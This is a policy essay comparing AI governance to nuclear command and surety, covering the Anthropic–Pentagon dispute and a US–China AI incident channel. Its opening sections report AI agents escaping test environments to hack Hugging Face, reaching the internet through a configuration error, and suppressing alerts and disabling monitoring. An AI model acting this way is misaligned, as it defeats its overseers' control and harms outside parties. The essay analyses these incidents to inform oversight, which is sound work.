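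OpenAI also had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't used it in these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he dismissed talk of rogue AI and called the attack the predictable result of a company culture that puts growth before safety. He also said it was one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that these were cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate attacks. No court has ruled on the claims.

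OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem. Anthropic has disclosed that its own models behaved unexpectedly, including by trying to hack outside websites. This makes OpenAI's culture a less complete explanation, unless its competitors share it.

Events after July fit less well with the view that ordinary management is enough. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI strengthened its test environments, but that the upgrades proved insufficient. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet and contact an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught the problem this time, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for eleven days, then resumed without internet access. The cause was again a mundane mistake, but people will always make some mistakes,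 and each is more dangerous when an agent is looking for them.

A more serious challenge to monitoring came in October, when OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the lawsuit as described in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor's approach can still work, but only if engineers can put the monitors beyond the agents' reach.

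None of these incidents shows that people would be unable to control a superintelligence. The agents in July misunderstood the scoring, got in one another's way and gained nothing from the attack. OpenAI could stop their test runs once it knew what they were doing. The tests also combined flawed containment, missing safeguards and impossible tasks, which customers wouldn't normally encounter together.

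This happened in testing, but that is only partly reassuring. Developers have to run a new model to learn how it behaves, so they have to contain it when they know least about it. The July incident, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", is good evidence that today's agents can defeat imperfect containment and knowingly go beyond their instructions.

### Applying the nuclear standard to AI

Gibbons starts from the companies' own warnings. She argues that if advanced models are an existential threat, as some experts claim, companies should treat them with the same level of surety as nuclear weapons. She wants stricter test environments first, and thinks public safety may also require delaying releases and strictly limiting AI systems that improve themselves. She doubts that full surety is possible, because models are spreading and their abilities keep changing.

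A one-in-a-billion limit is much stricter when it covers a weapon's whole lifetime than when it covers a single request to an AI model. If a country had 4,000 weapons, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of detonating by accident over its lifetime, the expected number of accidental detonations would be 0.000004. An AI model that handled a billion requests a day and failed dangerously once in a billion requests would average one dangerous failure a day. Most of those failures would be far less harmful than a nuclear explosion. Companies can't currently show that a model meets even the weaker per-request limit, just as they can't show that it meets reactor-style risk thresholds.

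The procedures are easier to borrow than the numbers. A July order from the Department of Energy (2026) forbids any operation on a nuclear explosive until a safety evaluation is complete and every finding of a failure to meet the standard is resolved. Under such a rule, OpenAI couldn't have restarted its tests on 7 July with the message board still unexplained. OpenAI has since moved toward such a rule. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report, says that any task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification.

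The report also describes the company's new stop system, Control Room. The software that runs a model checks with Control Room before producing an answer, and rejects the request if staff or a monitoring program has stopped the task. A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop working until it recovers.

American planners had a similar idea for bombers, which were to turn back unless they received authority to continue. The European Leadership Network (2025) discusses this "fail-safe" principle as a form of negative control, meaning protection against inadvertent use. Control Room also stops a model that doesn't receive permission, but it covers only models that request it. OpenAI says it continually checks for models running outside the system, but it couldn't stop a stolen copy on someone else's computers.

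Nuclear surety also involves outside judgement. The Defense Department holds American weapons for most of their lives, while a separate agency in the Energy Department designs them and shares responsibility for their safety. OpenAI signed agreements in November with four independent evaluators, including METR, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. The evaluators' access could reveal problems that OpenAI had missed, but it is a weaker safeguard than a safety rule that stops work until someone fixes the problem.

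All of these measures apply before release, when a company's interests are compatible with the nuclear standard. A breach like July's is expensive and embarrassing, and no customer benefits from an insecure test environment. After release the two conflict, because the military limits access to nuclear weapons to a small number of screened people, whereas an AI company makes money by giving as many people as possible access to its models. AI Frontiers also cites profit in explaining why models are so hard to contain.

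Companies have sometimes put caution first. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because of its hacking ability. It shared the model with trusted organisations to help them fix weaknesses in their software, and later offered the public a scaled-back version, Fable 5. This is a sensible compromise for a model that helps both attackers and defenders. But it would not satisfy Gibbons's condition if the model were as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, because governments do not sell the public nuclear weapons, even less powerful ones.

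## Whether governments should command AI as they command nuclear weapons

Anthropic has also limited what the American government may do with its models, and in 2026 a contract dispute about those limits grew into a fight over whether a private company should have that power. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon at first agreed to follow the company's ordinary usage policy, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. In January 2026 it asked to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes" instead.

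Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, the first being mass surveillance of Americans. In a statement quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the company said the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The second exception was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. Anthropic said today's models weren't reliable enough and offered to help improve them, but it didn't rule out such weapons forever.

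The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would bar it from military work. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government compel companies to serve national defence. Anthropic replied that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second implied it was essential.

On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and OpenAI said the same day that it had reached an agreement for classified work. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March.

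### The court rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of the laws, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about the dispute. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the record behind the government's justification "slim".

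On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people might die as a result. Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Anthropic later fixed the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, but the majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

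The two rulings are partly compatible. The law in the California case requires a bad motive, and the appeals court didn't dispute that Anthropic had none. The majority held that the other law, passed in 2018, doesn't require one. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The courts conflict on free speech, because the majority rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

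On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in a petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to a rehearing. The same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC that Anthropic's products were "definitely" a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Yet the military had used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

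The majority's reasoning would apply equally to a company that sold navigation software to the army and might refuse to let it work in battle, so it doesn't depend on any comparison with nuclear weapons. Commentators made the larger argument that governments should command AI as they command nuclear weapons.

### The argument from nuclear weapons

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at Davos that selling advanced chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, asked what would follow if Amodei were right. He argued that nuclear weapons limit what even a superpower can do, since the United States can bomb Iran but can hardly bomb North Korea. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, he wrote, "the U.S. would absolutely be incentivized to destroy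 that company". He concluded that Anthropic had to leave decisions about military use to Congress and the President; otherwise, the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

The economist Noah Smith reached the same conclusion in his Noahpinion post *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He argued that a state needs a monopoly on force because it can't enforce laws against someone who can defeat it, which is why Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs. If AI becomes as powerful as a bomb, Smith argued, a company that demands full control over it is demanding the right to own nuclear weapons.

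Both writers took their premise from AI executives. But Amodei made his Davos remark to argue for export controls, not to say who should command AI. In one sentence of an essay, he also compared AI to both nuclear weapons and the industrial revolution, and the second comparison suggests a different policy. The Pentagon's supporters have still used such warnings. In November a think tank aligned with Trump cited Anthropic's statements about the dangers of frontier AI when it urged the court not to rehear the case, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026).

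Most of these warnings concern future systems. Thompson says that current models are "obviously not yet" powerful enough to rival the American military. His argument therefore shows only that exceptions like Anthropic's two might become intolerable, not that those two already were in February 2026.

Thompson's argument is also mainly a prediction, which he calls "basic and brutal", that a government would crush a powerful rival. It doesn't show that the government should. Thompson separates his argument from one by Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril. Luckey argues that elected leaders, not executives, should decide how the military behaves. That is a reason for state command of military AI, but it would apply equally if AI were no more dangerous than a rifle.

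The American government hasn't destroyed companies for leaving nuclear weapons work. AT&T managed Sandia, the laboratory that engineers much of each American warhead, from 1949 until 1993, when it gave up the contract and the government hired another company. AT&T never owned the weapons or claimed a say over their use, so its departure is a precedent for a company that stops selling to the government, but not for one that sells with conditions.

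### Launching a missile and releasing a model

The President alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. An aide follows the President with a briefcase known as the "football", and the President proves his identity with a card called the "biscuit". The two-person rule applies to the crews who carry out the order, but no one else has to approve the President's decision.

Rebecca Gibbons, in War on the Rocks, lists three checks on the US President's sole authority to use nuclear weapons. Congress can impeach the President, the 25th Amendment lets the vice-president and a majority of the Cabinet declare the President unable to serve, and officers can refuse an order that violates the laws of war. She concedes that questions about how well these checks work are legitimate. If missiles are already approaching, Congress has no time to impeach the President, and an officer has only minutes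 to judge whether an order is legal. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the President's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls suggest that most Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority. Some other nuclear powers require more than one person to decide.

Gibbons compares the President's control of nuclear weapons to the concentration of power in AI companies, where one person can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. A former colleague of Sam Altman's said Altman wasn't the person who should have "his finger on the button". Unlike a nuclear strike, a release does its harm later, through what people do with the model. Altman and Dario Amodei also weren't elected, as the President was, and they answer to investors. Gibbons wants oversight and regulation of every company, which is much weaker than state command.

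She slightly understates the government's existing power, which was enough to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June. She also writes that the courts found the Pentagon's action against Anthropic "unlawful", but only the August ruling found that.

Presidential launch authority, the least supervised part of nuclear command, is a poor template for governing AI. It began as a way to stop generals from using the bomb on their own, and short missile flight times later gave presidents a reason to keep it. A company normally has weeks or months to test an AI model before release, which leaves time for a second institution to review the decision.

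### AI as industrialisation

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, answered Thompson in *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* (2026). He concedes that in Hegseth's place he would probably have refused Anthropic's terms too. He argues that no army could rely on Elon Musk's Starlink satellites if Musk reserved the right to cut off its access during wars he considered unjust. But he objects that the government threatened to destroy Anthropic's whole business instead of simply buying from someone else. Dean Ball, whose essay Smith quotes at length, also thinks the Pentagon should have cancelled the contract.

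Patel rejects the nuclear comparison because a bomb does one thing, whereas AI resembles industrialisation, a change across the whole economy with thousands of uses. He argues that by Thompson's logic, governments could have seized any factory they wanted during the industrial revolution. He also argues that although industry eventually made chemical weapons and bombers possible, free societies restricted those weapons without taking over industry as a whole. He wants governments to likewise prohibit destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and wants laws that limit the government's own use of AI, especially for surveillance.

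His history is slightly oversimplified, because democratic governments have sometimes commandeered industry. In 1942 the United States stopped the production of civilian cars so that factories could make weapons. But when President Truman seized steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. These cases suggest that a government can take command of a general-purpose industry in an emergency, but that a president may need the legislature's permission.

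Patel's other reason is that several companies make frontier models, so the government can find another supplier. OpenAI's agreement on the day of the ban supports this point. He concedes that if only one company could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, it would be unacceptable for that company to be private. He therefore disagrees with Thompson largely because he expects competition to continue.

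The evidence for that forecast is mixed. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing by 17 former officials, who cite the Pentagon's continued interest in Anthropic's Mythos as an example of the harm the ban could do. The ban would do little harm if every competitor had an equally good model. But a temporary lead in hacking is much less than a monopoly on military power.

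Rules about use work best when a person chooses to do something harmful, but nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face. Preventing accidents like that requires rules about how companies test and contain their models before anyone uses them.

### Does great danger require state command?

Governments leave many dangerous things in private hands. Companies own nuclear reactors, and private laboratories handle deadly pathogens, under rules that let officials stop them. Smith points out that a driver can commit mass murder with a car, but controlling cars like guns would devastate the economy. A technology's danger means that someone accountable must be able to intervene, but it doesn't mean that the state must own or run the technology.

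State command can also fail to address the danger. Smith worries about an angry teenager who tricks an AI agent into ordering a lethal virus from a laboratory. Giving the Pentagon full control over its own copy of Claude would do nothing to stop this teenager, but licensing, monitoring, or checks on laboratory orders might.

The case for command is much stronger when the decision is whether to use force. A supplier that judges each military operation makes the armed forces less reliable and gives a private company part of a public decision. A supplier may still know more about whether its product works, and that knowledge has a formal role in nuclear practice. The directors of the American nuclear weapons laboratories report every year on whether the weapons are safe and reliable. Their assessments reach the President, but the directors can't veto the use of the weapons. A similar procedure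 would suit Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, which was largely about reliability. It wouldn't settle the company's objection to surveillance, which would remain even if the technology worked perfectly.

In an interview with an Anthropic representative, the journalist Derek Thompson suggested that the nuclear comparison might apply only to the parts of AI that resemble nuclear weapons. Governments could then control the most dangerous capabilities without controlling everyday ones, such as working with spreadsheets. Because one model often has both kinds of capability, officials would have to restrict particular functions or users, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

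### The danger of concentrated state power

A nuclear bomb is almost useless for governing one's own country. AI could be very useful for it, and Patel illustrates this with surveillance cameras. He assumes that the United States has 100 million of them and that software examines one frame from each every 10 seconds. If each frame takes 1,000 tokens, the units in which companies price AI processing, and a million tokens cost 10 cents, the annual cost is

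$$10^8 \times (3.2 \times 10^6) \times 10^3 \times \frac{\$0.10}{10^6} \approx \$32 \text{ billion}.$$

Patel rounds this to $30 billion. He expects the price of a given capability to fall tenfold each year, which would bring the cost to about $3 million by 2030. The estimate leaves out the work of getting access to private cameras and following individuals from one to another, but it shows how surveillance that once needed an impossible number of staff could become affordable.

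Governments also depend on people who can refuse orders. Patel recalls that East German border guards didn't fire on the crowds in 1989, and the regime collapsed. A president with sole control of nuclear weapons still needs officials, soldiers and police to run the country, so their ability to refuse remains a check on the president's power. State command of AI would remove that check if obedient AI systems replaced many of these people.

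Luckey would reply that voters can remove a government that abuses its power. That is a good answer as long as elections stay fair, which is harder to ensure if the government can watch its opponents. Thompson and Patel both accept that AI removes practical barriers to surveillance and want new laws to replace them, but Patel doubts that a promise to use AI only lawfully is enough in the meantime. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had secretly interpreted an anti-terrorism law to permit bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

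Patel is also wary of giving a regulator power over "catastrophic risk" or "autonomy risk", because officials could stretch these terms to call a model deceptive for criticising tariffs, or dangerous for refusing to help with surveillance. This is a good reason to define a regulator's powers narrowly and let companies appeal, but a weaker reason to have no regulator. The investor Marc Andreessen mocked people who had wanted government control of AI and then opposed it in Anthropic's case. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who has long called for more government oversight, denies that this is hypocritical. Someone can consistently want rules for every developer and still object when the government tries to ruin one of them over a contract.

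Appeals to the courts may be least useful when officials describe AI as a weapon, because judges are less likely to question how a government controls AI the more firmly they believe it is like a nuclear weapon. According to Steptoe, the Washington judges resolved unclear points of law in the government's favour because national security was involved. When they refused to suspend the ban in April, they weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of military AI during a war, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

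## Warning time and the US–China channel for AI incidents

Courts and contracts can settle who commands AI inside the United States, but they would help little if an American AI system accidentally broke into Chinese computers. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. A headline in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) called it "nuclear-hotline-style", a reference to the link Washington and Moscow set up in 1963.

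### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way to report AI incidents that affect national security. Xi then visited Washington.

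The two governments published almost the same text afterwards. In the Chinese version, printed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they establish an AI Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The next exchange would take place "in November 2026". The White House wrote "by November 2026" and replaced AI with "SI", for super intelligence, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. Trump uses that term for all AI, so the American text presumably covers today's systems too. The White House said both leaders had agreed to the new term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

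Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. They also haven't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify. The definition matters because a government might gladly explain an intrusion by runaway agents but keep quiet about a theft that exposed its poor security.

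Trump also limited what he would share. He put the American lead at a year or more and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### What followed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day Trump told other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports. A day later he announced that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails". He didn't explain what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*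 (2026).

Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding is broader but much vaguer, since navies already have defences that can fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot.

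The promised exchange was still pending when the summit ended. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade negotiations. It isn't clear whether the exchange took place. Guo Shan, an economist quoted by CNA, thought the scandal over diverted Nvidia chips had probably made talks on AI safety less likely. She said Chinese officials saw a fight inside the American government and didn't know whom they could talk to.

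The two governments' earlier AI talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, had a similar problem. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China treated those talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States wanted to manage specific risks. Trade negotiators may be good at steadying the relationship, but they need technical staff to compare tests of hacking ability.

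### How the 1963 hotline worked

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. He had his final offer read out on Radio Moscow because that was faster than diplomatic channels. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to a direct link.

The hotline, often imagined as a telephone, connected teleprinters in Moscow and the Pentagon by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language. Written messages gave translators time to work and leaders time to think. Operators tested the line around the clock.

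President Johnson used the Moscow–Washington hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967 to explain why he was sending aircraft towards the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship that Israeli forces had attacked. Without that message, Soviet commanders could have mistaken the aircraft for an American intervention in the war. They could also check his explanation by watching where the aircraft went.

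The hotline offered no way to verify that a message was true, and it did little about false alarms. Neither government used it to check the alarms of 1979 and 1983. In 1979, data meant for training made American warning computers display a large Soviet attack, which officers dismissed after checking satellites and radar. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite alarm was false, partly because it showed only five missiles.

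A hotline also works only if the other side answers. The American and Chinese militaries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined.

A lesser-known 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent for the AI channel. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to give advance notice of missile tests that would go beyond its own borders in the other's direction. An AI version could require a government to give notice before a company ran large tests of hacking ability, so that if an agent strayed outside the test, the other government would already have an explanation.

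### A confidence-building measure

Erica Lonergan, in War on the Rocks (2026), argues for judging the channel as a confidence-building measure rather than as arms control. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, defines such measures as actions states take to build trust and prevent inadvertent conflict, usually through transparency, notification and monitoring. The AI channel wouldn't limit what either country could build, and the agreement contains no verification or enforcement. It could still be useful if both governments wanted to avoid an unintended war.

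Lonergan's main concern is AI in military decisions. Some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, have been quick to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. She also cites a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran. A channel would be most useful in a case like this, because one government could ask the other about what it believed it had seen.

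The Cold War record gives her some optimism. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972, and in 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange notifications. Washington and Moscow later used nuclear channels for cyber incidents too. They extended the centres' work to cover such incidents in 2013, and in October 2016 President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

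Lonergan expects such measures to have limits because they are voluntary and easy to abandon. For example, in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that the Vienna Document, a European agreement, calls for. Governments can also come to treat the talks as an achievement in themselves and lose sight of their purpose. Lonergan thinks the nature of AI and the state of US–China relations add further difficulties. But she also sees a less obvious benefit in shared practices, because a government can notice when its rival departs from them. If China stopped reporting a kind of incident it had always reported, the United States could treat the change as a warning.

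### Why a government might not believe an alert

Christopher LaRoche, who has also written about the limits of the nuclear comparison, called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November. He was thinking of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. If AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in China or the United States, he wrote, it is unclear how the government responsible could assure the other that the intrusion wasn't deliberate.

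A simple calculation shows how hard that is. Suppose the victim thinks there is a probability $q$ that the attack was deliberate. A government whose agents escaped by accident would say so with probability $a$, and one that attacked on purpose would tell the same story with probability $b$. After hearing the explanation, the victim should put the probability of a deliberate attack at

$$\frac{qb}{qb + (1-q)a}.$$

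If a government would always claim an accident, whether or not the attack was deliberate, a call making that claim leaves the probability of a deliberate attack at $q$. To change that probability, the message has to include something a real attacker would be reluctant to give away, such as the stolen passwords or a way to shut the agents down. If a government that had an accident would always hand these over, and a deliberate attacker would do so only one time in ten, receiving them lowers the probability of a deliberate attack from 50 percent to about 9 percent.

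This evidence has to come from a company, which is a large difference from 1963. Johnson knew where his aircraft were because the navy reported to him. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week after the attack on Hugging Face to work out that the agents were its own, and no government could have passed on a warning before then. A channel between the two governments therefore needs a second channel between each government and its AI companies, with a rule on how soon the companies must report. It also needs someone at each end who understands what the company has found.

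### Scientific, strategic and tactical warning

The hotline dealt with only one part of nuclear warning, the hours or days of a crisis. People had known about the danger for much longer.

Scientific warning is the time between a discovery and the first weapon based on it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the first bomb exploded six and a half years later. Within weeks of the discovery, physicists knew to measure how many neutrons a splitting nucleus released, because a chain reaction might be possible if the average was more than one. By spring 1939, several laboratories had found that it was. AI has had important discoveries, such as the transformer in 2017, but researchers have no theory for working out which measurement would show that superintelligence was possible or how far away it was.

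Strategic warning comes from things a rival has to build or test, such as enrichment plants and missiles, but it can also come from a rival's silence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. But this kind of warning has often failed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, when the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for it to have one.

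Satellites can also photograph data centres, but the images don't show what a model will be able to do. Even its developers can't reliably predict that. A sign comparable to a nuclear test therefore tends to come from inside a company, which may keep it secret.

Tactical warning comes after an attack has begun. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a submarine near the coast may take less than fifteen minutes. Confirming the launch uses part of that time, leaving a president perhaps ten minutes to decide. These times are dangerously short, but they are fixed by physics, and planners can prepare for them.

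Unlike a missile, an attack by AI agents has no fixed flight time. Agents may do damage within minutes or stay hidden in a network for months. The danger with missiles is that someone reacts to a false alarm before checking it, whereas the first clear sign of an AI attack may come after the damage is done, as it did in July. The US and China would then use the AI channel mostly to explain attacks, which is worth doing because a government might be about to retaliate for an attack that nobody ordered.

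### What could serve as a sign

Tests of new models provide the most direct evidence. OpenAI rates how much its models could help with cyberattacks. A "High" model could, for example, automate a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. A "Critical" model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in February 2026 and named its first "Critical" model about seven months later, on 1 September.

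Seven months is much less time than governments usually take to pass a law. But OpenAI defined the levels and judged its own models, and it gave the "High" rating in February as a precaution, without firm proof that the model had reached that level. The short interval is therefore good evidence that a company's view of its models can change quickly, but it doesn't reliably measure how fast the models improved.

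Trends can give earlier notice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tracks how long a hacking task would take a human expert and which tasks models can complete. In late 2025 it estimated that the length of task doubled about every eight months, and it has shortened that estimate repeatedly since. If the doubling time is $D$, models go from tasks of length $h_0$ to tasks of length $h_1$ in

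$$t = D \log_2 \frac{h_1}{h_0}.$$

Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a 40-hour working week requires 5.3 doublings. If each doubling takes eight months, a government has about three and a half years to prepare. If each takes four months, it has less than two. Repeated corrections have all shortened the estimated doubling time, so an official who plans around the latest estimate should allow for the next one being shorter still. Officials also can't tell from a trend in test scores at what task length the real danger starts.

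Incidents are the least orderly kind of warning sign, but they can reveal what tests miss because they show how models behave around real systems and careless people. A year with few reported incidents could mean that safeguards had improved or that nobody had noticed the failures.

### The case that there is time to adapt

Some apparently sudden jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the tests. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford re-examined tasks on which larger language models had seemed to gain an ability abruptly. Many of the tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. When the researchers gave partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly with model size.

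A task with ten steps, all of which must succeed, shows why. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time finishes the task 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step it finishes 60 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it finishes 90 percent. Someone who tracks only finished tasks sees a sudden jump that they would have anticipated by measuring the steps. This supports better testing and counts against the idea that dangerous abilities must appear without warning. But the harm itself can still come suddenly, because a hospital's records are stolen only when the whole attack works.

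Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gradual change for a different reason. They argue that a technology affects the world only as people adopt it. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain workers before they gained much. If AI follows the same course, governments can watch the early users and correct mistakes before everyone depends on it.

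That argument is fairly persuasive for jobs, medicine and most of public administration. It is weaker for hacking, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for society to adopt anything. One group with a capable model can start the day it gets access, while defenders have to repair millions of machines that belong to other people. The amount of warning we get therefore depends on the danger. A regulator could reasonably take years to regulate AI in hiring and still want emergency powers over a model that finds software flaws.

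### Has AI had its Hiroshima?

The *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval published in Russian argues that the world can't wait for a worse AI incident before acting, though some people think governments will act only after a disaster. According to the essay, the use of the bomb in 1945 turned fear into political action, and AI has not yet had such a decisive moment. The escapes from test environments in 2026 are unlikely to have that effect, the essay argues, because they are remote from most people's lives, they have caused no large-scale damage, and experts disagree about what they mean.

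Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, is gloomier, putting the chance of some AI disaster at over 90 percent. He cites the claim, from a paper by the think tank Chatham House, that global coordination will require a major crisis, and he considers even this too optimistic. He thinks the competition between companies for profit and between the United States and China for power could survive an AI Hiroshima.

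The incidents of 2026 have already had some effect. OpenAI paused training, and the US and Chinese governments agreed on a channel that did not exist a year earlier. Trump had long insisted that regulation would help China, so even a vague promise of joint guardrails was a change. KJZZ notes that he made the promise as growing technology outages at home led him to replace the White House's cyber director. He had also just lost the midterm elections, and nobody outside the White House knows how much each of these influenced him. Small incidents can evidently lead to limited agreements, but none has yet led to a binding rule.

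Hiroshima is a poor example of a disaster that led to control. Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin set up a committee with sweeping powers to build a Soviet bomb. The American stockpile grew from a handful of weapons to about 31,000 in 1967. Fear did change American policy. On 10 August 1945, Truman ordered that nobody use another bomb without his express approval, and within a year Congress had moved atomic energy from the army to a civilian commission. But the US–Soviet hotline and the first treaty restricting nuclear tests came only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis and years of protest about radioactive fallout. Hiroshima probably also helped make later leaders reluctant to use the bomb, though that effect was slower and is harder to measure.

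The bombing of Hiroshima showed other governments that nuclear weapons worked, which made them want their own. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986 created no such incentive. The Soviet Union didn't warn its neighbours, and workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. In September governments adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and it took effect in October.

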